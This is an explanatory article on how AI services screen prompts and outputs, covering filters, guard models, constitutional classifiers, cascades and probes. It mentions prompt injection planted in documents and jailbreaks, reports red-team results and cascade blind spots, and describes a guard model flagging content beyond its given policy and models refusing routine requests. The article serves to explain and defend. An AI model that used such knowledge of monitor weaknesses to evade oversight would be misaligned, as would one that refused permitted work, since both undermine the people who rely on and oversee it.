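# How generative AI services screen user inputs and model outputs before delivery

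## What does it mean to screen a request and its answer?

Screening means automatically checking what a user sends to a generative AI service, and what the service's model produces, before the answer reaches the user. These services include chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many products that other businesses build on the same models. Each runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece in response to a prompt. The companies that make these models train them to decline dangerous requests, but the training sometimes fails. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes input and output filtering as an additional layer that works when the model is used and can catch what the training missed.

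The checking program is usually a classifier. It scores content for categories such as self-harm or hate speech, and the service acts when a score passes a threshold.

### The path of one request

When a user sends a chatbot a question with a document attached, the service combines the message with the earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the business that built the chatbot, then passes everything to the model. The first check, on the user's message, can run at this point without delaying the answer. In a guide for developers, OpenAI starts the check and the model at the same time. If the check flags the message, the program cancels the model's work and sends a stock apology. The developer may then have paid for text that nobody will read, but other users get their answers sooner.

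The guide gives three examples of this arrangement. A user who says they "would kill for" a cup of coffee gets suggestions on where to find one. A user who says they want to hurt some people and asks how gets the apology. A request for a detailed description of a scene from a violent film passes the input check, but a second check blocks the model's answer. Checking only the request is not enough, because an unobjectionable request can produce an answer that the service does not want to show.

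Many chatbots now open files, search the web and call other programs, known as tools, before they answer. This brings in material that the user didn't write, and a web page or attached document can contain instructions that a third party planted to steer the model. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its Foundry platform, therefore lists four points at which a check can run: the user's input, the call the model proposes to send to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. The two middle points apply only to agents, meaning models that act through tools, and are still in preview.

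Checks can also run while the model is writing its answer. Many services stream the answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it, so a check that runs only at the end is too late to stop the user from seeing the earlier parts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's defences for its Claude models, describes a classifier that can flag an exchange at any point during generation. The final check can run on the finished answer, just before delivery. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (attempts to get prohibited help past a service's safeguards), groups checks in much the same way, by whether they run before, during or after the model's processing. Its middle group covers methods that examine the model's internal workings as it runs, which is narrower than checking a half-written answer.

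Providers differ on what happens when the check itself fails. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the response carries an error note, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. A developer who does not look for the note will not know that the filter failed. *Moderation & Guardrailing*, from the French AI company Mistral, describes a setting that lets developers choose to block the request when the check fails.

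### What happens to a flagged item

A service can block a flagged item, replace it, redact part of it, cut it short, send the request to another model, warn the user, or record the flag and deliver the item anyway.

Blocking is the simplest action a filter can take. When a filter in Google's Gemini API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) blocks a prompt or an answer, the caller gets an error code and none of the blocked content, as Google's *Safety settings* explains. People using a finished product seldom see that code, because the business behind it usually shows a message instead. Some platforms provide the replacement themselves. Google's tool for building agents offers a choice between a fixed text, a newly generated response and a handover to a different agent, according to Google's *Guardrails*.

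Redaction removes the offending part of an item and keeps the rest. *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a mask that replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. Masking works only for sensitive information, because a name can be removed from a paragraph cleanly, while a paragraph of dangerous advice has no separate part to remove.

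An answer can be cut short when it is streamed. Microsoft's service sends the answer in segments until one triggers the filter, then stops, so the user keeps only the beginning.

Rerouting flagged requests is a newer approach. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how a developer can have a flagged request sent automatically to another Claude model, often a less capable one. This is called a fallback. In one example, Claude Fable 5 declines a request on cybersecurity grounds and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. The response names the model that wrote it. For some categories, Anthropic recommends no fallback, and the request remains declined.

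OpenAI runs an extra check on some biological and cybersecurity requests before it returns an answer. The check can delay the answer, and the user may see a notice. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the notice does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules.

In the mildest form of screening, the service reports what it finds but blocks nothing. OpenAI lets a developer request moderation scores along with a generated answer. The model answers as usual, and the developer decides what to do with the result. AWS has a similar "detect" mode, meant for testing a filter on real traffic before it blocks anything. Because flagged content may still be delivered, a count of flags from one service is not comparable with a count of blocked answers from another.

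### Refusals, social-media moderation and account review

A filter is separate from the model, though people often mistake its blocks for the model's own refusals. When a model refuses, it generates the refusal itself, because of how its maker trained it. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour; when one blocks an answer, it clears the text and gives the model no feedback.

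Loosening the filters therefore does not stop the model itself from refusing. In an April 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reported setting the violence and self-harm filters to their most lenient level and still getting "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" for things like booking medical appointments. The post does not establish the cause. The message could just as easily have come from the model as from a filter, and the changed settings would affect only the filter.

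The terminology is also confusing, because Anthropic's API labels a stop by one of its classifiers a "refusal", while most researchers use that word for the model's own decision to decline. Here "refusal" always means the model's own decision.

Outside researchers have to infer from the form of a refusal whether it came from a filter or from the model's training. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined 156,486 replies from 14 models asked to describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. About 3.3% were refusals in the broad sense. The researchers sorted these into error messages, canned replies (the same text, word for word, in answer to different questions) and generated replies, and they assumed that the first two came from filters and the third from training. That assumption is reasonable for error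 messages but less certain for canned replies, because a model can also learn in training to repeat a stock sentence exactly. Both mechanisms can also act on the same reply, as OpenAI cautions that a refusal that discusses the harmful subject may itself trigger a flag.

Much of the vocabulary for screening comes from the older practice of social-media moderation. The European Union's Digital Services Act defines content moderation as activity aimed at illegal or rule-breaking material "provided by recipients of the service", meaning users, and lists measures such as demotion, removal and account suspension. A platform thus mostly acts on what users post for others to see, whereas a chatbot's output check acts on text that the company's own model has just written, usually for a single reader, with no feed in which to demote it. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025)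 regard extending the concept to chatbots as "not self-evident", though they find part of it useful. They use "active moderation" for a layer added on top of the model and "passive" moderation for training. Their example of active moderation is Microsoft's Copilot, which from May 2024 appeared to have an added layer that blocked answers to prompts about elections.

Account review looks for a pattern across many messages over a longer period, whereas screening judges one message, usually within moments. Microsoft considers how often and how severely a customer's traffic triggers its classifiers, may have authorised employees read the flagged content, and notifies the customer once those employees confirm abuse. According to OpenAI, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 receives an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue,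 usually for seven days.

The same classifier scores can feed both processes, so outsiders can't always tell them apart. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a case where the difference is visible. For most organisations, suspicious activity above a threshold leads to a temporary loss of access. For some customers, whose agreements mean OpenAI does not retain their data, OpenAI adds checks that can stop an individual request, and only these added checks are screening in the strict sense.

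### Who sets the checks

The company that runs the model is the provider. The business that builds a product on it, say a bank with a customer-service chatbot, is the deployer. How they divide control over the filters varies.

Microsoft's filters cover violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, each at four levels of severity (safe, low, medium and high). By default, they block anything rated medium or high in both prompts and answers. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every deployer can move that threshold up or down, but needs Microsoft's approval to switch a filter off or have it label content without blocking it. The check for instructions hidden in documents is off until the deployer turns it on. If a deployer builds an agent, the agent's settings completely override those of the underlying model, so a lax agent setting applies even when the model's own setting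 is strict.

Google combines fixed protections with adjustable filters. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, the protections against severe harms such as child exploitation are always active, and deployers cannot change them. Deployers can adjust the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. These filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5, which Google attributes to the model's "inherent safety". A deployer who keeps the default settings therefore gets four filters set to medium from Microsoft, but only the fixed protections and the model's own refusals from Google.

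"Medium" also means different things at the two companies. Microsoft's levels measure how severe the content is, while the Gemini API's levels measure how likely it is to be unsafe. Google gives the example that "The robot punched me" might score as more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many readers would find the second more severe. (On Google's cloud platform for businesses, the default method uses both probability and severity.) A deployer who copies settings from one provider to the other will therefore get a different filter.

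Users usually have no control over this screening. Noels and colleagues had to rerun their prompts with the filters at a standard setting to reproduce what users of the Gemini app would see, because those users could not adjust the filters.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

An example in Google's documentation shows what a threshold does. The developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter gives the answer a harassment score of 0.72 out of 1, which counts as medium. At the strictest setting, the filter blocks the answer. If the developer had chosen to block only high scores, the filter would have let the same text through.

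Most people would call that block a false positive, which is harmless content that the filter flags. A false negative is the opposite mistake, harmful content that the filter misses. Recall and precision summarise a filter's performance. Recall is the share of harmful content that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged content that is harmful. The following invented counts are for a filter that has checked 1,000 messages.

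| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The filter caught 80 of the 100 harmful messages, so its recall is 80%. Of the 125 messages it flagged, 80 were harmful, so its precision is 64%. Its flag rate, the share of all traffic it flags, is 12.5%. Its false positive rate, which is easy to confuse with precision, is 5%, because it flagged 45 of the 900 harmless messages. A provider could truthfully advertise that its filter stops only one in twenty harmless messages, even though more than a third of the messages it stops are harmless.

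Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful messages. If the higher threshold flagged 60 harmful and 10 harmless messages, precision would rise to about 86% and recall would fall to 60%. OpenAI's guide suggests that a creative-writing platform might accept this trade-off on certain sensitive topics to allow more creative freedom. Precision would be lower in practice because harmful messages are rarer than the one in ten in the table.

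### Early history

The first tools developers used for this job came from moderating human conversation. Google's Perspective API estimated the probability that a comment was toxic, threatening or insulting. Google acknowledges that at launch the API gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups, because words such as "gay" or "muslim" had appeared disproportionately in abusive comments and the classifier had generalised from them. In 2022 OpenAI released its moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers could run on any text, and used Perspective as the baseline for comparison. The version in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) also accepts images. Both tools used a fixed list of categories, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) faults that first generation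 for handling new categories and long chatbot conversations poorly. In 2023 Inan and colleagues at Meta introduced Llama Guard, which used a language model as the classifier and judged both the prompt and the answer. Such guard models were more flexible, but they too typically learned a set list of categories, and adding a new one could mean retraining the model.

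## What methods decide whether content is allowed?

Guard models are the newest method, but the older ones remain in use. Most services combine word lists, databases of known images and trained classifiers, because each detects different content and costs a different amount to run.

To compare these methods, suppose someone sends a chatbot this borderline question: "I'm a nurse on a medical ward. What is the lethal dose of paracetamol for an adult?" Nurses have good reason to ask because they treat patients who have taken overdoses, but someone thinking of suicide could type the same words.

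### Word lists and patterns

The simplest filter compares a text with a list of forbidden words and phrases. The program puts the text into a standard form, for example by making everything lower case, then looks for each entry and returns a match or no match. A filter can also use patterns, which match any text with a given shape. Sixteen digits in groups of four are probably a payment card number, and the program can test this with the arithmetic check built into card numbers.

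Blocklists cost almost nothing to run, and a developer can see exactly which entry caused a block. New entries take effect at once, so a company can block a phrase within hours of noticing a problem. The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a ready-made profanity list and lists that customers write themselves. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* suggests that developers block keywords and web addresses associated with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). For its own services, OpenAI uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed (OpenAI, 2025). A few services have also blocked particular people's names.

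A list of banned words is weak because it matches spelling and ignores meaning. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Matching only whole words prevents that kind of error, but a list still can't distinguish a slur used as an insult from the same slur quoted in a news report or a victim's complaint. Lists also miss synonyms, misspellings and languages nobody has added.

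A blocklist that contains "lethal dose" rejects any question with that phrase, whether it comes from a nurse, a pharmacology student or a crime novelist. Adding "I'm a nurse" makes no difference. The same list allows the nurse to ask how much paracetamol is dangerous, although the answer would be much the same.

### Matching images against known abuse material

Hash matching detects images that child-protection organisations have already identified as CSAM. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file to identify it. The service computes the hash of each upload and compares it with a list of hashes of known material, so it never needs to hold the illegal images.

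An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Services therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. One method OpenAI recommends is PDQ, a free tool from Meta. PDQ first shrinks the image to a 64 by 64 grid of brightness values. It then applies a cosine transform, which expresses the grid as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and keeps 256 of the coarsest. For each of these, it records a 1 if the pattern's strength is above the median and a 0 if it is below, producing a 256-bit hash.

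To compare two images, the program counts the positions where their hashes differ. Unrelated images differ in about 128 positions on average, and Meta recommends treating a difference of about 30 or less as a match. Nearly blank images can match by accident, so PDQ also returns a quality score that helps services ignore them.

A hash match links an upload to a specific image that somebody has already examined, which makes it firmer evidence than a classifier's estimate. Matching takes little computation, but companies have had difficulty getting access to the tools. They need both the hashing software and a list of hashes, and some suppliers offer only one. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, an organisation that builds free safety software, describes scarce documentation and unclear procedures for getting access.

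Hash matching cannot recognise a new image, because an image that nobody has reported is not on the list. Image generators produce new images, so hash matching does little to screen their output. It is more useful for screening uploads. OpenAI has observed users uploading CSAM to ChatGPT and asking for detailed descriptions of it. The company checks uploads with hash matching and a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to stop the model from complying. AI-generated images can be added to the lists once somebody has identified them, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such images in the United States, now offers a list of them.

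Services also look for known text. Microsoft offers optional checks for output that reproduces song lyrics, articles or code from public repositories. When the code check finds a match, it can return the repository's address and licence, so the developer can credit the source instead of blocking the answer.

### OpenAI's classifier for new abuse images

To find new abuse images, a service needs a classifier that estimates what a picture shows. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes one built with Thorn. The classifier converts an image or video into a list of numbers called an embedding, deletes the original, and computes its scores from the embedding alone, so the vendor never stores the illegal material.

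On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own image classifier for this purpose. It separately indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate it on restricted data from past cases. The tool is free, but organisations must apply for it and be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. OpenAI's general moderation service can't replace it, because that service's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, and OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to it.

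OpenAI tested the new classifier on images that users had uploaded. The company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing classifier while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse, and reviewers would have about half as many images to check. The comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both classifiers miss.

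Three early users of the classifier reported results that measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which measures precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which measures recall on one kind of material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules for bans.

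OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it performs. ROOST calls it the first for any CSAM classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups listed. If the test images resemble real cases, the classifier is more likely to miss abuse of Black children than abuse of children in those other groups.

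Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, and they point out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because the rivals publish no such figures. Their praise is not entirely independent, since one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which helped OpenAI launch the tool. The unflattering figures come from OpenAI's own card, which also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children. OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

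### Classifiers that score each category

Most text screening relies on classifiers trained on labelled examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented one, the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

The team first defined five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divided some of them by severity. A call to kill everyone in a group falls in a more severe class of hate than a claim that the group is dishonest, and quoting a hateful remark to comment on it is not a violation. The definitions involve compromises. For example, "I will kill you" counts as violence, even though it would be unremarkable in a novel.

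People then label examples according to these definitions, but finding enough harmful examples is difficult. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large batch of real traffic, and people labeled some texts chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In an experiment with batches of about 2,000 texts, random selection would have produced about two examples of self-harm per batch, and active learning about 37.

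To check the labels, the auditors reviewed ten texts per category that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. They didn't use a random sample because about 97% of randomly selected texts were harmless, so a labeller who marked everything as harmless would have agreed with an expert about 97% of the time.

OpenAI built the classifier from a small GPT model. It replaced the model's last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with eight small networks, one for each of the five main categories and three severe subcategories. Each network produces a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model until its scores match the human labels as closely as possible.

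The source of the training examples made a large difference. Markov and colleagues trained versions of the classifier on three sets of data and tested each on real OpenAI traffic. The scores in the table summarise precision and recall across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 real examples also added |
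|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The classifier was nearly useless at detecting self-harm until it was trained on examples from real traffic. Public datasets are mostly short posts from sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while people send language models much longer texts. A business that trains a filter only on public data should therefore test the filter on its own traffic before relying on it.

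Like Perspective, OpenAI's classifier learned accidental associations. An early version classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Another version flagged "all immigrants", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. The team added synthetic sentences that applied the same insult to either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket, so that neither the insult nor the group's name was enough to predict the label. This reduced the bias but did not remove it.

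In a further test, the researchers kept deleting parts of each training text as long as the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16. A short phrase was usually enough to keep the score high, so on many texts the classifier behaved rather like a learned word list. The researchers estimated that about 97% of these phrases were actually unsafe.

OpenAI's current moderation model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, is based on GPT-4o and scores content in thirteen categories. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced it in September 2024, and it was still the latest version OpenAI listed in May 2026. New categories include "illicit", which covers advice on committing crimes such as shoplifting. Developers can use the model for free. Only about 5% of the 2022 training examples were in languages other than English,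 and OpenAI reports that the current model is more accurate than its predecessor across forty languages.

Each category has its own threshold, and the service flags a text if any score exceeds its category's threshold. Adding a category can therefore add false positives. If each of thirteen categories wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand, and no two flagged the same message, the filter would wrongly flag thirteen in a thousand.

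OpenAI designed the current scores to be calibrated, so about 30 of every 100 texts with a score of 0.3 are expected to violate the category. This lets a developer derive a threshold from how harmful each kind of mistake is. If *M* is the harm of missing a violation and *F* the harm of a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when the score exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). A service that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag anything above 0.1.

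That calculation works only if the calibration holds for the developer's own traffic and continues to hold when the model changes. OpenAI warns that policies based on its scores may need adjusting when it updates the model. Its API returns the flag without the threshold used to set it, and one user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* complains that developers can only guess at the threshold. Mistral lets developers set a threshold for each of its eleven categories. A classifier can also give a joke a high score. In an example from Mistral's documentation, a suggestion to "start planning how we are going to take over the world" scores 0.97 for dangerous and criminal content.

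The OpenAI category closest to the nurse's question is self-harm instructions, which covers encouragement to self-harm and advice on how to do it. The question contains neither, so it should pass under that definition. It may still score higher than an ordinary medical question, because "lethal dose" is the sort of phrase found in training texts about suicide. The answer is more likely to be stopped than the question, since a specific amount of a specific drug resembles instructions. This is also one of the model's weakest categories. In OpenAI's tests, the model scored 0.673 here on the measure used in the table, compared with 0.950 for sexual content.

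Mistral's categories lead to a different result because one of them, "health", covers any attempt to obtain detailed medical advice. The nurse's question fits that category whatever its purpose. A hospital could disable the category by setting its threshold to 1, but it would then have no check on medical advice. Neither company's list has a category for requests that are acceptable from a nurse but alarming from a person in crisis.

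### Guard models that apply a written policy

A guard model can draw that distinction if the developer describes it in a written policy. The developer supplies the policy with each item to check, and the model judges the item against it. In the simplest version, shown in OpenAI's developer guide, the developer asks an ordinary model, GPT-4o mini, to check messages for "political content, misinformation". The developer can change those words to check for something else.

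Meta's Llama Guard was an early model built to decide whether content is allowed. It takes in a list of categories with descriptions, followed by the conversation, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with the categories violated. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score. Meta trained it on about 14,000 labelled prompts and answers in six categories. During training, the researchers randomly removed categories from the instructions and changed the correct answers to match, so that the model would learn to apply whichever list it was given. It still worked best on categories similar to those it was trained on.

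OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, to work through whatever policy it receives and write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The model comes in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and anyone can download it. OpenAI recommends it for classifying content against a policy and advises against using it as a chatbot.

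The main advantage of a policy-reading model is that its rules can be changed quickly. If a dangerous stunt starts spreading among teenagers, a service that uses a category classifier has to collect examples, have people label them and retrain the model. With a policy-reading model, somebody adds a paragraph to the policy, and the new rule applies to the next message. The same model can also apply different rules for different products. OpenAI publishes policies on teenage safety for gpt-oss-safeguard and encourages developers to adapt and translate them. A human reviewer can also check the model's written reasoning, although it may not reflect what determined the verdict.

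Reasoning models need more computation than category classifiers. A classifier produces all its scores in one pass, whereas a reasoning model may write several paragraphs about a single message. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss-safeguard, it acknowledged that this makes the model slow and expensive to run on all of a service's traffic, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Developers have tried to reduce the computation by using smaller models, such as the one in *CoPE* (2025). Many services run the reasoning model only on messages already flagged by a check that needs less computation.

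Guard models can also depart from the policy they receive. In OpenAI's guide, the model checks the message "I want to hurt them. How can i do this?" for political content and misinformation. It marks both as absent but flags the message anyway, on the grounds that it expresses a desire to cause harm. Most services would want to catch that message, but the policy did not cover it. If a developer's policy allows something that models usually treat as harmful, the model may still sometimes flag it.

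A hospital could give its staff chatbot a policy that allows questions about toxic and lethal doses that concern patient care, but flags any message in which the writer expresses a wish to harm themselves or somebody else. Under that policy, the model should let the nurse's question through. A homework app for teenagers could use the same model with a policy that flags every request for a lethal amount of medicine, in which case the model should stop the nurse's question.

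The model still has no way to verify that the writer is a nurse. The hospital can solve this outside the filter by requiring staff to log in, but a general-purpose chatbot usually has only the user's sentence to go on. Its provider has to set a policy on whether to accept users' claims about their profession. Accepting them lets anyone get the answer by claiming to be a nurse, but rejecting them deprives real nurses of a useful source of information.

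### Training examples generated from rules

Developers can also use a written policy to generate training data for a conventional classifier. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), chiefly to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Generated data is useful here because real requests of that kind are rare, and collecting detailed answers to them would be dangerous.

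The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and allow. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model then wrote many prompts and answers for each kind. The researchers varied these by paraphrasing, translating and adding known styles of jailbreak, and included many harmless requests to limit false positives. Each example's label came from the rule it illustrated, so nobody had to label the examples one by one. The researchers used this data to train one classifier to check what users send and another to check what the model writes.

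Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, the resulting classifiers cannot apply a new rule immediately, because the developer first has to change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. That is still much faster than collecting human labels, and the finished classifiers do not need to process a long policy with every message. However, running them added 23.7% to the computing power needed to answer requests. Later versions reduced this overhead by running lighter checks first.

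Markov and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier reported a seemingly contradictory result, under different circumstances. Adding a large amount of automatically labelled synthetic text made their classifier worse. The team already had a large, carefully labelled collection of real examples, and it generated the synthetic text with GPT-3, which produced far weaker writing than the models of 2025 do. The team suspected that wrong labels had caused the decline. It did benefit from small, carefully designed synthetic sets, such as the sentences about black blankets. Synthetic data is most valuable where real examples hardly exist, as with chemical weapons.

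Classifiers of this kind make the most mistakes where the constitution is vague or the generated examples differ from what people write. Chemistry students, for instance, phrase their questions in ways that a language model may not reproduce in its examples. Finding these gaps requires testing the classifier on real traffic.

### How image and video services screen requests

Image and video generators use the same methods at more points, because a request can include pictures as well as words. They usually have up to four steps: checking the prompt, rewriting it, checking any uploaded photographs and checking the finished picture.

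The service first applies classifiers to the text of the request, and often to any attached image, because harmless text and a harmless image can be harmful together. For example, "Show this man being arrested" is an ordinary request for a cartoon character, but with a photograph of a neighbour it could produce false evidence of a crime. Stopping the request at this stage also uses the least computing power, because the service has not yet started generating a picture.

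Some services rewrite a request instead of refusing it. When OpenAI added its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, the chatbot expanded each short request into a detailed prompt, and in the same step removed the names of public figures and described branded products in generic terms. A request for a named politician on a skateboard might produce an unidentified person in a suit on a skateboard. Microsoft listed prompt transformation among its default safety settings in 2024. Rewriting avoids many refusals, but users can receive something other than what they asked for without knowing why. Developers who used DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API could see the revised prompt, which the API returned with the picture.

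A classifier cannot tell from an uploaded photograph whether the person shown consented to its use. OpenAI avoided this problem when it launched its video model Sora 2 in September 2025 by rejecting all video uploads and any uploaded image that showed a realistic person. A classifier can enforce such a rule fairly well because it only has to decide whether a realistic person is present. The rule also blocked harmless uses, such as animating an old family photograph. Sora 2 handled consent separately by letting people record themselves and choose who could use their likeness.

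The last check examines the finished picture, because the generator may add details that nobody asked for. OpenAI built an image generator into GPT-4o in 2025 and checked its finished pictures with classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model that compared them with the company's content policies.

OpenAI tested that generator with conversations designed to produce prohibited images. With only the checks on prompts and finished pictures, the system avoided an unsafe result in 96.9% of cases and fulfilled 89.9% of harmless requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the system avoided an unsafe result in 97.5% of cases but fulfilled 83.0% of harmless requests. The tests included more borderline requests than ordinary users make, so the rates would differ in normal use.

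Businesses that build their own image services can send the generated images to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, but it checks images for only six of its thirteen categories, which cover sexual content, violence and self-harm. An image sent without text scores zero in the other categories, including hate and harassment, whatever it shows, so a developer who treats that zero as a clean result would let a racist caricature through.

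The endpoint also classifies pictures by what they show, regardless of their purpose. In OpenAI's guide, the sample program labels a photograph of the First World War "not safe" because it matches a category that covers any depiction of violence. A history publisher would need a higher threshold for violence, or a guard model with a policy that allows historical photographs.

Video takes more work to screen than a still image because ten seconds at 24 frames per second contain 240 images, and the meaning may depend on movement or speech. For Sora 2, OpenAI checked video frames and a transcript of the audio. Checking only some frames costs less but can miss something that appears briefly.

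Some companies start by filtering the data they use to train their models. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes using hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep sexual content out of its video models' training data. A model trained on less of this material should be less able to produce it, but it may still combine harmless things it has learned into prohibited imagery, so the finished video still needs to be checked.

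## How do providers combine these methods in one system?

The most accurate checks cost the most to run, and nearly everything people send to a chatbot is harmless. A provider that ran its best classifier on every message would spend most of the money checking harmless ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both avoid this with a cascade, in which a cheap check screens all the traffic and a more expensive one screens only what the first check flags.

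Anthropic published a detailed account of its system in January 2026, and OpenAI did the same in July. Anthropic's system is meant only to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The nurse's question about paracetamol falls outside both, so other filters would have to handle it. In the fields they do cover, the companies worry less about a single bad answer than about a universal jailbreak, because building a weapon takes many steps and someone without training would need reliable help with most of them.

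### Judging an answer together with its prompt

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers in 2025, one to check the prompt and one to check the answer without seeing the prompt. But an answer such as "Use half as much and leave it overnight" could be about bread dough or a toxin, and only the prompt shows which. After further testing exposed weaknesses in this separation, Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It scores the prompt alone, then repeatedly scores the prompt and answer together as the model writes. The researchers built it without special training, by giving the whole exchange to the kind of classifier they already used for prompts.

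To compare the two designs, Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for breaking them, a practice called red-teaming. The testers had eight questions about weapons and looked for one method that would get detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded the answers, and an answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic classed a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions. Testers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate.

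Anthropic set the thresholds so that each system would block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Otherwise, either system could have stopped more attacks simply by blocking more of everything. The exchange classifier improved on the older pair of classifiers but needed about 50% more computing power, because the pair used a smaller model to check the answers.

### What a cascade saves

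Suppose a large classifier uses three units of computing per request and a small one uses one. Checking 1,000 requests with the large classifier takes 3,000 units. In a cascade, the small classifier checks all 1,000 requests, using 1,000 units, and flags 100 of them for the large classifier, which uses another 300. The total is 1,300 units, less than half as much, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it.

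Those numbers match Anthropic's first cascade. Its small classifier was about a third the size of the large one, passed about 10% of traffic to it, and accounted for about 77% of the total compute. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, mainly because a newer version of the large classifier used three times less by itself. Everything else, including the cascade, contributed a factor of about 1.8.

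The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because a flag at this stage only triggers another check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to referring a case to a manager. The system blocks the answer only if the large classifier confirms the flag.

However, the large classifier never checks the harmful requests that the small one misses. If the small classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and the large one catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90%. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal test data, accepting that the large classifier would have to check more requests.

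### The activation probe

Most of the remaining computing overhead came from the small classifier, a separate language model that had to process every exchange in full. Anthropic replaced it with an activation probe, which reuses computation Claude has already performed.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations, which normally serve only to produce the text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

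*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

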